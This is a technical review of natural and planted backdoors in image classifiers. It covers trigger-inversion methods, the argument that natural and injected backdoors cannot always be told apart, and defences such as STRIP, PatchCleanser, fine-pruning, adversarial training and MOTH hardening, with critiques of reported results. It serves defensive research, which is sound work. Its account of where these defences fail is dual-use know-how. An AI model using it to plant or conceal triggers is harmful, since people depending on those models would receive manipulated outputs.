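The team computes adversarial examples for the smoothed model without choosing a target class. If the original model is poisoned, these examples often contain vivid patches of colour related to the planted trigger. A person selects a suspicious region, either cuts it out or makes a plain patch of the same colour, and tests the resulting patch as a trigger on other pictures.

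On poisoned models with two or five ImageNet classes, the resulting 30-by-30-pixel patches often worked better than the original triggers. For one five-class model, the best patch had an ASR of 89.2%, compared with 72.6% for the attacker's trigger. Patches made the same way from clean models caused few errors. Sun and colleagues concluded that "clean classifiers are not broken by our method".

They also tested whether other people could use the method to recognise poisoned models. Fifteen people with a computer science background, in three groups of five, each judged 50 models from TrojAI's practice round. The group using smoothed models was right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for the group using adversarial examples from the original models and 52% for the group using maps of the pixels that most influenced the model. Triggers made by the first group had an average ASR of 97% on poisoned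 models and 6% on clean ones.

The method reached an attack success rate of only about 2% when Tao and colleagues ran it on a clean ImageNet model. The size of the patch does not explain this low rate, because a 30-by-30-pixel patch covers 1.8% of a 224-by-224 picture, twice the area of the natural VGG16 trigger.

The more likely explanation is how the method searches. Trigger inversion fits one pattern to many pictures, but the smoothing method alters each picture separately, without a target, and a person then cuts out whatever stands out. The smoothing method will therefore find a pattern only if the model responds to it strongly enough that it appears without a search for a shared trigger. Sun and colleagues also use very strong noise, which probably hides the fine or random-looking patterns that many natural triggers contain.

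The method may still help to identify planted triggers. If smoothing reveals planted triggers and hides natural ones, a pattern that survives smoothing is evidence of tampering. The 97% and 6% figures support this, though they come from the simplest TrojAI models. In rounds 1 to 3 the method's average ASR on poisoned models fell from 95% to 82%, and Sun and colleagues left out models with filter triggers. They also planted a black-and-white trigger in a model that recognises pandas. The smoothed model showed no obvious patch of colour, because black and white are normal colours for a panda. They could still cut out patches that worked, but an inspector would have had less reason to suspect tampering.

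### Triggers from a single picture

Sun and Kolter, in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, developed an automatic version called SmoothInv. It averages the model's class probabilities over 40 noisy copies of a picture and looks for a change p that solves

minimise −log G(x + p)_t, subject to ‖p‖₂ ≤ ε

where G(x + p)_t is the average probability of target class t. The search uses one picture x and has no mask or size penalty. Because ε fixes the size of the change in advance, the outlier test cannot identify the attacker's target. Sun and Kolter instead apply the change to other pictures. In the four poisoned models they studied, it had a high ASR if t was the attacker's target and hardly worked for other classes.

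One of these models had a planted single-pixel trigger. From one image, SmoothInv produced a perturbation with an average ASR of 99.5%. Pixel reached 43% and Neural Cleanse 0%, but neither is designed to work with so little data.

This suggests that planted and natural triggers differ in strength in a way that trigger size does not measure. For most classes, the easiest way to change one picture's label is specific to that picture and does not work on others. A planted trigger is such a strong shortcut that a search starting from any picture tends to find it. Natural triggers that work on many pictures can still exist, but a search may need many pictures to find them.

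However, the normal classes in this comparison belonged to poisoned models, and Sun and Kolter leave detecting such models to future work. A more direct test would run SmoothInv on the clean VGG16, using the target class of its 0.9% patch. If the changes computed from single pictures failed on other pictures, SmoothInv would have distinguished a known natural trigger from planted ones. If the changes worked, SmoothInv would cause false alarms too.

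### Can any scanner always tell the difference?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can tell a natural backdoor from an injected one without assumptions about the data or the attack. They study how to find poisoned images in a training set, which most defences do by looking for outliers. They object that nobody has a precise description of normal image data, so a planted trigger may be just another feature of the data.

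In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet's training set and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the modified dataset tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when they contained a hat. Yet "cat" is the correct label for a picture of a cat in a hat, and an honestly collected dataset could contain many such pictures.

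Khaddaj and colleagues also give examples that need no tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer". The tennis ball is a weak example because "tennis ball" is arguably a correct label for the altered picture. The hat example is stronger because adding a hat to a picture of a horse does not make "cat" a correct label.

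The argument also applies to scanners, which have less information because they are given only the finished model and a few pictures. Suppose an honest photographer and an attacker happen to produce identical training sets full of cats in hats. Two developers who train on these sets with the same program and the same random numbers will get identical weights. One model has an injected backdoor and the other a natural one, but nobody could tell which is which by examining the weights.

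This rules out a perfect scanner, but a scanner can still be useful. Most attackers in the literature plant polygons, coloured squares or filters, which are unlikely to appear by chance with one false label. EX-RAY's TrojAI results show that an assumption about such attacks can remove most false alarms. But an attacker can learn from each assumption what to avoid. *Neural Cleanse* assumes that planted triggers are small, for instance, and Khaddaj and colleagues point out that their hats are not small.

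They propose another assumption, that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To measure strength, they define g(k) as the model's average output on pictures that contain a feature when exactly k training pictures contain it. The strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the model. An extra picture of a rare dog breed helps the model recognise that breed a good deal, while an extra picture with grass in it changes almost nothing. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some natural feature were stronger than the planted one, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. This reply partly gives up on the distinction, because the method looks for the most dangerous feature, whoever put it there.

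The measure might still separate the two in many cases. If a natural trigger relies on a colour that thousands of pictures share, adding one more picture should make little difference, whereas a planted trigger usually depends on a small number of copies. The repeated birthday cake in CC3M would be an exception, since it might look as strong as an attack. But measuring strength requires the training data. To illustrate the definition, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10, though their detection algorithm uses an approximation that needs less compute.

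Someone who has only the finished model could try the recovered trigger on a second model that a trusted party trained for the same task. Natural triggers often work across models with similar data and architectures, as the transfer tests on CIFAR-10 showed. An arbitrary planted pattern, like the yellow square in *BadNets*, should affect a clean model much less. A trigger that works on the suspect model but not on the trusted one would suggest tampering. It would not prove it, because some natural triggers also fail on other architectures, and a planted trigger made from a common feature of the target class could work on both models.

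## Which defences work against natural backdoors?

Two defences seem to work against small natural patches. One hides parts of the picture before classifying it, but fails if the trigger's pixels are scattered. The other, called hardening, retrains the model on pictures that carry triggers, which makes triggers larger or less reliable but doesn't remove them. Most other defences target injected backdoors and do little against natural ones.

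### Checking pictures as they arrive

STRIP is a program that tries to reject pictures with triggers before the model acts on them. It blends the incoming picture with many clean pictures, one at a time, and runs each blend through the model. If the incoming picture is clean, the model's answers tend to vary. If it has a planted trigger, the model tends to keep choosing the target class. STRIP measures the difference with Shannon entropy:

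H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the model's probability for class i. If the model gives four classes a probability of 25% each, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one class 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. STRIP rejects pictures whose blends have unusually low entropy.

Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on their 20 clean ImageNet models. They set the cut-off so that STRIP wrongly rejected 1% of clean images, then tested it on 1,000 images with natural triggers. With universal patches, STRIP missed fewer than 20% of the triggered images on only four models. It met that mark on one model with label-specific patches and on none with feature-space triggers.

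They explain that a planted trigger is foreign to clean pictures, whereas a natural one uses features that the model learned from them, so a natural trigger no longer stands out when blending mixes it with similar features. But Zhang and colleagues found that a universal perturbation dominates the model's logits, and a trigger that strong should dominate the blends too. Blending may instead weaken the trigger. Blending two pictures equally halves the trigger's contrast, and the search only ensured that it worked at full contrast. Poisoned training can make a model respond to a planted trigger so strongly that it still works at half contrast.

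The test may also be slightly too strict, because it seems to count every picture with a trigger, whether or not the trigger worked. At an ASR of 75%, the trigger would fail on a quarter of the pictures, and accepting those alone would put STRIP above the 20% threshold.

Activation Clustering looks inside the model instead. It takes all the pictures that the model puts in one class and records their activations in the last hidden layer. A standard algorithm, k-means, splits them into two groups. If some of the pictures are there only because of a planted trigger, they should form a group of their own. The silhouette score measures how well the groups separate. For one picture it is

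(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other pictures in its group and b is the average distance to the pictures in the other group. A picture with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75, and a picture midway between the groups scores about 0.

On the ImageNet models, the scores for sets of clean pictures overlapped with those for sets with natural triggers. Many clean sets had some of the highest scores, so a program using this method would have flagged them first. This fits the explanation that natural triggers use normal features. A patch that activates the same neurons as a real junco puts the picture among the real juncos. A class that contains two kinds of picture, such as birds in flight and birds on branches, can also split neatly into two groups without any trigger.

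### PatchCleanser's double masking

Another approach hides the trigger without first detecting it. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this for any image classifier and can guarantee correct answers on some pictures. It assumes the attacker controls every pixel in one small region anywhere in the picture.

PatchCleanser classifies the picture 36 times, each time with a mask blanking out a different square. The squares overlap and are large enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. On a clean picture the 36 predictions are usually the same, and the program returns that prediction.

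Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a picture of a dog to make the model answer "cat". Most masks leave the patch visible, so most answers are "cat". At least one mask hides it, and the answer with that mask is usually "dog". When the answers differ, the program takes each mask that gave a minority answer, keeps it in place, and adds each of the 36 masks in turn. If all the new answers match the minority answer, the program returns it. If no minority answer passes this test, the program returns the majority answer.

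If the model classifies a clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, PatchCleanser is guaranteed to give the right answer on that picture whatever patch of the assumed size is added. Anyone with the clean picture and its correct label can check this condition. With 36 masks, there are 666 combinations to check, counting each mask paired with itself.

To see why, call the mask that hides the patch M. With M in place, the attacker's pixels are gone, so the condition ensures the correct answer, "dog", whatever second mask the program adds. The 36 first answers can't all be "cat", because M gives "dog". If "dog" is the minority answer, M passes the second round. A wrong minority answer always fails that round, because one of the second masks is M, which restores "dog" and breaks the agreement. So if "dog" is the majority answer, the program returns it.

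The masks have to be wider than the patch because they cannot start at every pixel. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, a mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide to cover a patch of width p. A patch covering 2% of an ImageNet picture is about 32 pixels wide. With six positions in each direction, the spacing is 33 pixels, so each mask is 64 pixels wide and covers about 8% of the picture. The model must still recognise the picture with up to 16% of it hidden.

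Xiang and colleagues define certified robust accuracy as the share of test pictures that meet the condition. No attacker can force the accuracy below this share, even one who knows exactly how the defence works. The table gives their results on ImageNet for a ResNet and a vision transformer.

| Square patch | ResNet, clean accuracy | ResNet, certified | Transformer, clean accuracy | Transformer, certified |
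|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the picture | 81.7% | 58.4% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 81.6% | 53.0% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 81.4% | 50.0% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

Without the defence, the two models were 82.3% and 84.8% accurate on clean pictures, so the defence lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The best earlier method certified only 26.0% of pictures against a 2% patch, with a clean accuracy of 54.6%. PatchCleanser's main drawback is that it is slow. The transformer took about 0.67 seconds per picture with 36 masks. A setting with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of pictures.

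Later work has kept the double masking and changed other parts of the defence. *PatchCURE* (2023) also applies the masks to a model's intermediate features, to balance robustness, accuracy and the amount of computation. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) changes how the classifier is trained so that it handles masks better. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the approach to images with several labels, and still treats PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single-label classifiers.

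### Why the reported 0.20% is misleading

Tao and colleagues report that PatchCleanser's certified robustness was 0.20% for natural patches and 0% for the other triggers they tried, including dynamic and feature-space ones. The 0% is unsurprising for triggers that alter the whole picture, since no mask can hide them, but the 0.20% for natural patches is harder to believe.

PatchCleanser's guarantee covers a natural trigger if it is a compact square of no more than 1% of the picture. The proof holds for every pattern in such a square, so no search for natural triggers can find one that defeats it. With the ResNet in the table, PatchCleanser would classify at least 58.4% of the pictures correctly. The figure would be lower for a model that classifies masked pictures poorly, but only an extremely fragile model would reach 0.20%.

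Trigger size does not explain the result either. Under the survey's 6% limit, the largest compact patch would be about 55 pixels wide. Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1% of pictures against a patch 64 pixels wide, and 20.5% against one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the picture.

The triggers' shape could explain the failure. The search counts changed pixels but does not require them to be adjacent. Two changed pixels in opposite corners make up only 0.004% of an ImageNet picture, but a single square mask would have to cover the whole picture to hide both. Tao and colleagues attribute the failure partly to triggers that spread over a large area, though their examples are input-aware and composite triggers, not patches.

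How they ran the test may be another cause. They write that they applied PatchCleanser to "certify inherent backdoor samples", which suggests they ran the certification check on pictures that already had triggers. That check is meant for clean pictures. If a picture contains a trigger, most pairs of masks leave it visible, the model gives the wrong answer, and the check fails. The result would be close to 0% even if the defence itself removed every trigger.

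A fair test would run PatchCleanser's double masking on pictures with natural triggers, count the correct answers, and report compact and scattered triggers separately. PatchCleanser offers real protection against an attacker who sticks a printed patch on an object, because that trigger has to be compact, but an attacker who edits image files can scatter the pixels.

Xiang and colleagues measured how much the guarantee weakens when the attacker can vary the patch's shape or use two patches. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy against a 1% square was 68.2%. It fell to 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle covering 1% of the picture, which required masks of six different shapes. For two separate 1% squares it was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for one 2% square. Each additional patch multiplies the number of mask combinations, so the method can't extend to a trigger made of hundreds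 of separate pixels.

### Removing neurons

The model's owner can also try to repair it. Fine-pruning is based on the idea that a planted backdoor uses neurons that are idle on clean pictures. The owner runs clean pictures through the model, removes the neurons with the lowest activations, and briefly trains the rest on a small clean set.

Tao and colleagues applied fine-pruning to the CIFAR-10 models, allowing accuracy to fall by less than 2%, then searched the pruned models for new triggers. The ASR of natural patches did not change. Feature-space triggers became slightly less effective, with a larger drop on one VGG19 model that was already less vulnerable. This is strong evidence against fine-pruning as a defence, because the new search rules out the possibility that pruning only broke the old triggers.

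This is probably because the neurons behind a natural trigger respond to features that the model uses on ordinary pictures, so a method that keeps active neurons will keep them too. Tao and colleagues report similar failures for adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) and neural attention distillation (NAD), but give no numbers. NAD trains a copy of the model on clean pictures and then adjusts the original so that its internal features match the copy's.

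### Adversarial training

Adversarial training retrains a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, so that the model will give the same answer when an image is changed by no more than some limit ε. Tao and colleagues downloaded five ResNet50 models that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, each with a different ε for the ℓ2 norm, and searched them for triggers.

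At smaller values of ε, patches still had an attack success rate above 70%. At ε = 5.0, the search found only triggers that were well above the permitted size and so didn't count as natural backdoors. But that model's accuracy on clean images was 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for an ordinary ResNet50, and few developers would accept a loss of nearly 20 percentage points.

Patches can still work after this training because they are large changes in ℓ2 norm. A 22-by-22 patch has 1,452 colour values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for these models, and the patch changes each value by 0.5, the ℓ2 norm is 0.5 × √1,452, or about 19. That is nearly four times the largest limit, so the training never included a change that large.

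Results for feature-space triggers were inconsistent. The ASR fell to 20% on the model with ε = 1.0, whose accuracy was 70.43%, but it was 60% on the model with ε = 3.0. Tao and colleagues conclude that robustness to stronger adversarial examples doesn't necessarily make a model more robust to natural backdoors. It is also possible that the search missed a better trigger on the model with ε = 1.0.

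### Class distance and MOTH

Hardening uses triggers themselves as the training material. Tao, Liu and colleagues, in *Model Orthogonalization*, a 2022 paper, introduced a version called MOTH. They define the distance from class a to class b as the size of the smallest trigger that moves pictures of class a to class b:

‖a → b‖ = min over T of the average of ‖T(x) − x‖

where T is a trigger and x is a picture of class a. No one can find the true minimum, so they estimate it with *Neural Cleanse*. They search three times for a trigger that flips 90% of 100 pictures and keep the smallest result, measured as the sum of the mask values. In one ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, the distance was 45 from plane to car and 67 from car to plane.

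The distances often don't match what people would expect. In an ordinary ImageNet model, the trigger sizes, summed over the three colours, were 615 from turtle to bird and 1,058 from dog to cat. Dogs look much more like cats than turtles look like birds, so the turtle trigger probably relies on something other than the animals' visible differences. MOTH is designed to increase all the distances without losing much accuracy.

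The defence first searches for one universal trigger per class and records how hard it was to move images from each other class into that class. It then picks a pair of classes, searches for a trigger in each direction, and pastes the triggers onto pictures of the two classes. It trains the model on these pictures with their correct labels, so the model learns to ignore the triggers. It repeats this with other pairs until accuracy has fallen by a preset amount.

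Training on both directions at once worked better than training on each separately. Separate training pushed the boundary away from planes and towards deer, and the next step pushed it back, so the two distances rose and fell in turn. In a test on ResNet20, the average distance grew by 79% with separate training and by 109% with joint training.

Choosing the right pair saves time, because some pairs have little room to improve. The distance between deer and horse hardly grew during training, while the distance from bird to horse rose from 37 to 61 in 38 steps. MOTH favours pairs whose distance has been growing. It scores each pair by adding up its past percentage gains, halving the weight of each gain at every later step. If a distance went from 40 to 50 and then to 55, the gains are 25% and 10%, and the score is 12.5% + 10% = 22.5%. MOTH picks a pair at random 30% of the time, to avoid neglecting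 one because of a single bad measurement. Without this scheduling, training took four times as long for almost the same result.

The next table gives the average class distance for four of the models, with accuracy on clean pictures in brackets.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary | Ordinary, then MOTH | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained, then MOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 53 (91.5%) | 110 (90.3%) | 210 (74.9%) | 271 (74.0%) |
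| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 61 (92.3%) | 93 (91.5%) | 201 (76.0%) | 327 (75.1%) |
| Network in Network, SVHN | 65 (95.6%) | 131 (95.0%) | 90 (91.6%) | 137 (91.4%) |
| ResNet32, SVHN | 55 (95.2%) | 161 (94.5%) | 78 (92.9%) | 138 (92.5%) |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distances more than MOTH did, but it lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, MOTH increased the distances more and kept accuracy higher. Across five ordinary models, including the four compared here, MOTH increased the distance by 113% on average and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. NAD made the average trigger 5% smaller on the same five models, which supports the claim that it does not help against natural backdoors.

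The distances after hardening come from new searches on the hardened models. These searches still found natural triggers, roughly twice as large as before. A size of 110 corresponds to about 11% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, above the survey's 6% limit for patches. An attacker who doesn't mind a more visible patch could still use such a trigger.

Hardening also helps scanners avoid false alarms. The best scanner had wrongly flagged 32 clean TrojAI models, and after hardening with MOTH it flagged six of them. But Tao and colleagues hardened only these clean models, which a user couldn't do without already knowing which models were clean and which were poisoned. They suggest that developers harden their models and publish the class distances with them, so that a backdoor injected later would show up as an unusually small distance.

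Some classes are so similar that they remain close even after hardening. For two traffic signs that differed by one arrow, hardening raised the distance from 1,842 to 3,964, still below the size of a planted trigger in the same competition (4,215). The tests also covered only tasks with at most 45 classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain if MOTH could train on only a small fraction of them.

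### Hardening against other triggers

In their later study of natural backdoors, Tao and colleagues kept MOTH's training loop but replaced *Neural Cleanse* with their own search framework. They hardened a CIFAR-10 model once with patches and once with feature-space triggers. The table gives the ASR of each type of natural trigger.

| | Original | Hardened with patches | Hardened with feature-space triggers |
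|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Dynamic | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Input-aware | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Composite | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0.00% |
| Sunrise style (DFST) | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

Patch hardening works well against patches and also against dynamic triggers, which were not part of its training. If the patch trigger was universal, an attack success rate of 26.93% means that it caused the model to assign only about 19% of images from other classes to the target class. Accuracy fell by 2.03 points, slightly more than the "less than 2%" that Tao and colleagues claim.

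Hardening a model against one kind of trigger gives little protection against other kinds. The sunrise style still had an ASR of 73.28% after patch hardening, and patches still had 82.12% after feature-space hardening. A developer would need to harden the model against both, and the study does not test whether one model can keep both protections. Neither kind of hardening affected composite triggers, though it is doubtful that these count as backdoors.

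The fall in ASR for input-aware triggers, from 21.02% to 9.56%, is weak evidence that hardening works, because 21.02% is only about 11 points above the 10% baseline for universal triggers. The original model is probably the ResNet18 from the survey, since the two have exactly the same patch ASR. In the survey, input-aware triggers reached 50.00% on that model and filters reached 84.08%, compared with 21.02% and 47.56% in the hardening test. The hardening test therefore seems to have used weaker searches or harder target classes, and it may have missed triggers in the hardened models too.

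The 0.00% for filters is also odd if the trigger was universal, because it is below the 10% baseline. Perhaps the search found no trigger within the size limit and the team recorded this as zero.

Tao and colleagues wrote in the 2022 preprint that hardening "can remove backdoor vulnerabilities studied in this paper". In the 2024 version, they claim only that it might remove them "to some extent", which fits the table better.

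The main work on hardening since MOTH comes from the same research group. *DECK* (2022) deals with pervasive triggers, which change the whole picture, such as filters. For these triggers, it reports larger increases in class distance than MOTH achieves. This supports hardening models against each kind of trigger with a method made for it, though independent tests would be more convincing.

### Would a stronger search find new triggers?

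A stronger search would probably find better triggers in hardened models. MOTH uses *Neural Cleanse* both to produce triggers during training and to measure distances during evaluation, so a model could learn to resist the patterns this search tends to find while remaining vulnerable to others. On ordinary models, Pixel found triggers that changed far fewer pixels than those found by *Neural Cleanse*, and nothing suggests that hardening removes this difference.

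For a CIFAR-10 model, Tao and colleagues also measured the distances with ABS, which MOTH had not used in training. The average rose from 166 to 490 after hardening, a larger gain than the 108% measured with *Neural Cleanse*, so the model had learned more than how to defeat one program. But ABS found larger triggers than *Neural Cleanse* even before hardening, so this result doesn't show how the model would hold up against a stronger search.

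The hardening test in the later study is less conclusive. Tao and colleagues do not state whether they searched for new triggers in the hardened models or reused triggers from the original model. If they reused them, the drop from 94.99% to 26.93% shows only that the old patches stopped working. If they searched again, it shows only that one search, with a 6% limit on patch size, no longer found a good patch. MOTH's results suggest that somewhat larger patches would still work.

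Running Pixel on the original and hardened models, with many random starts and no size limit, could settle whether hardening works against triggers not used in training. The test would compare the smallest patches that reach the same attack success rate (ASR) on each model. If they were about the same size, the hardened model would have learned to resist only the triggers it was trained on.
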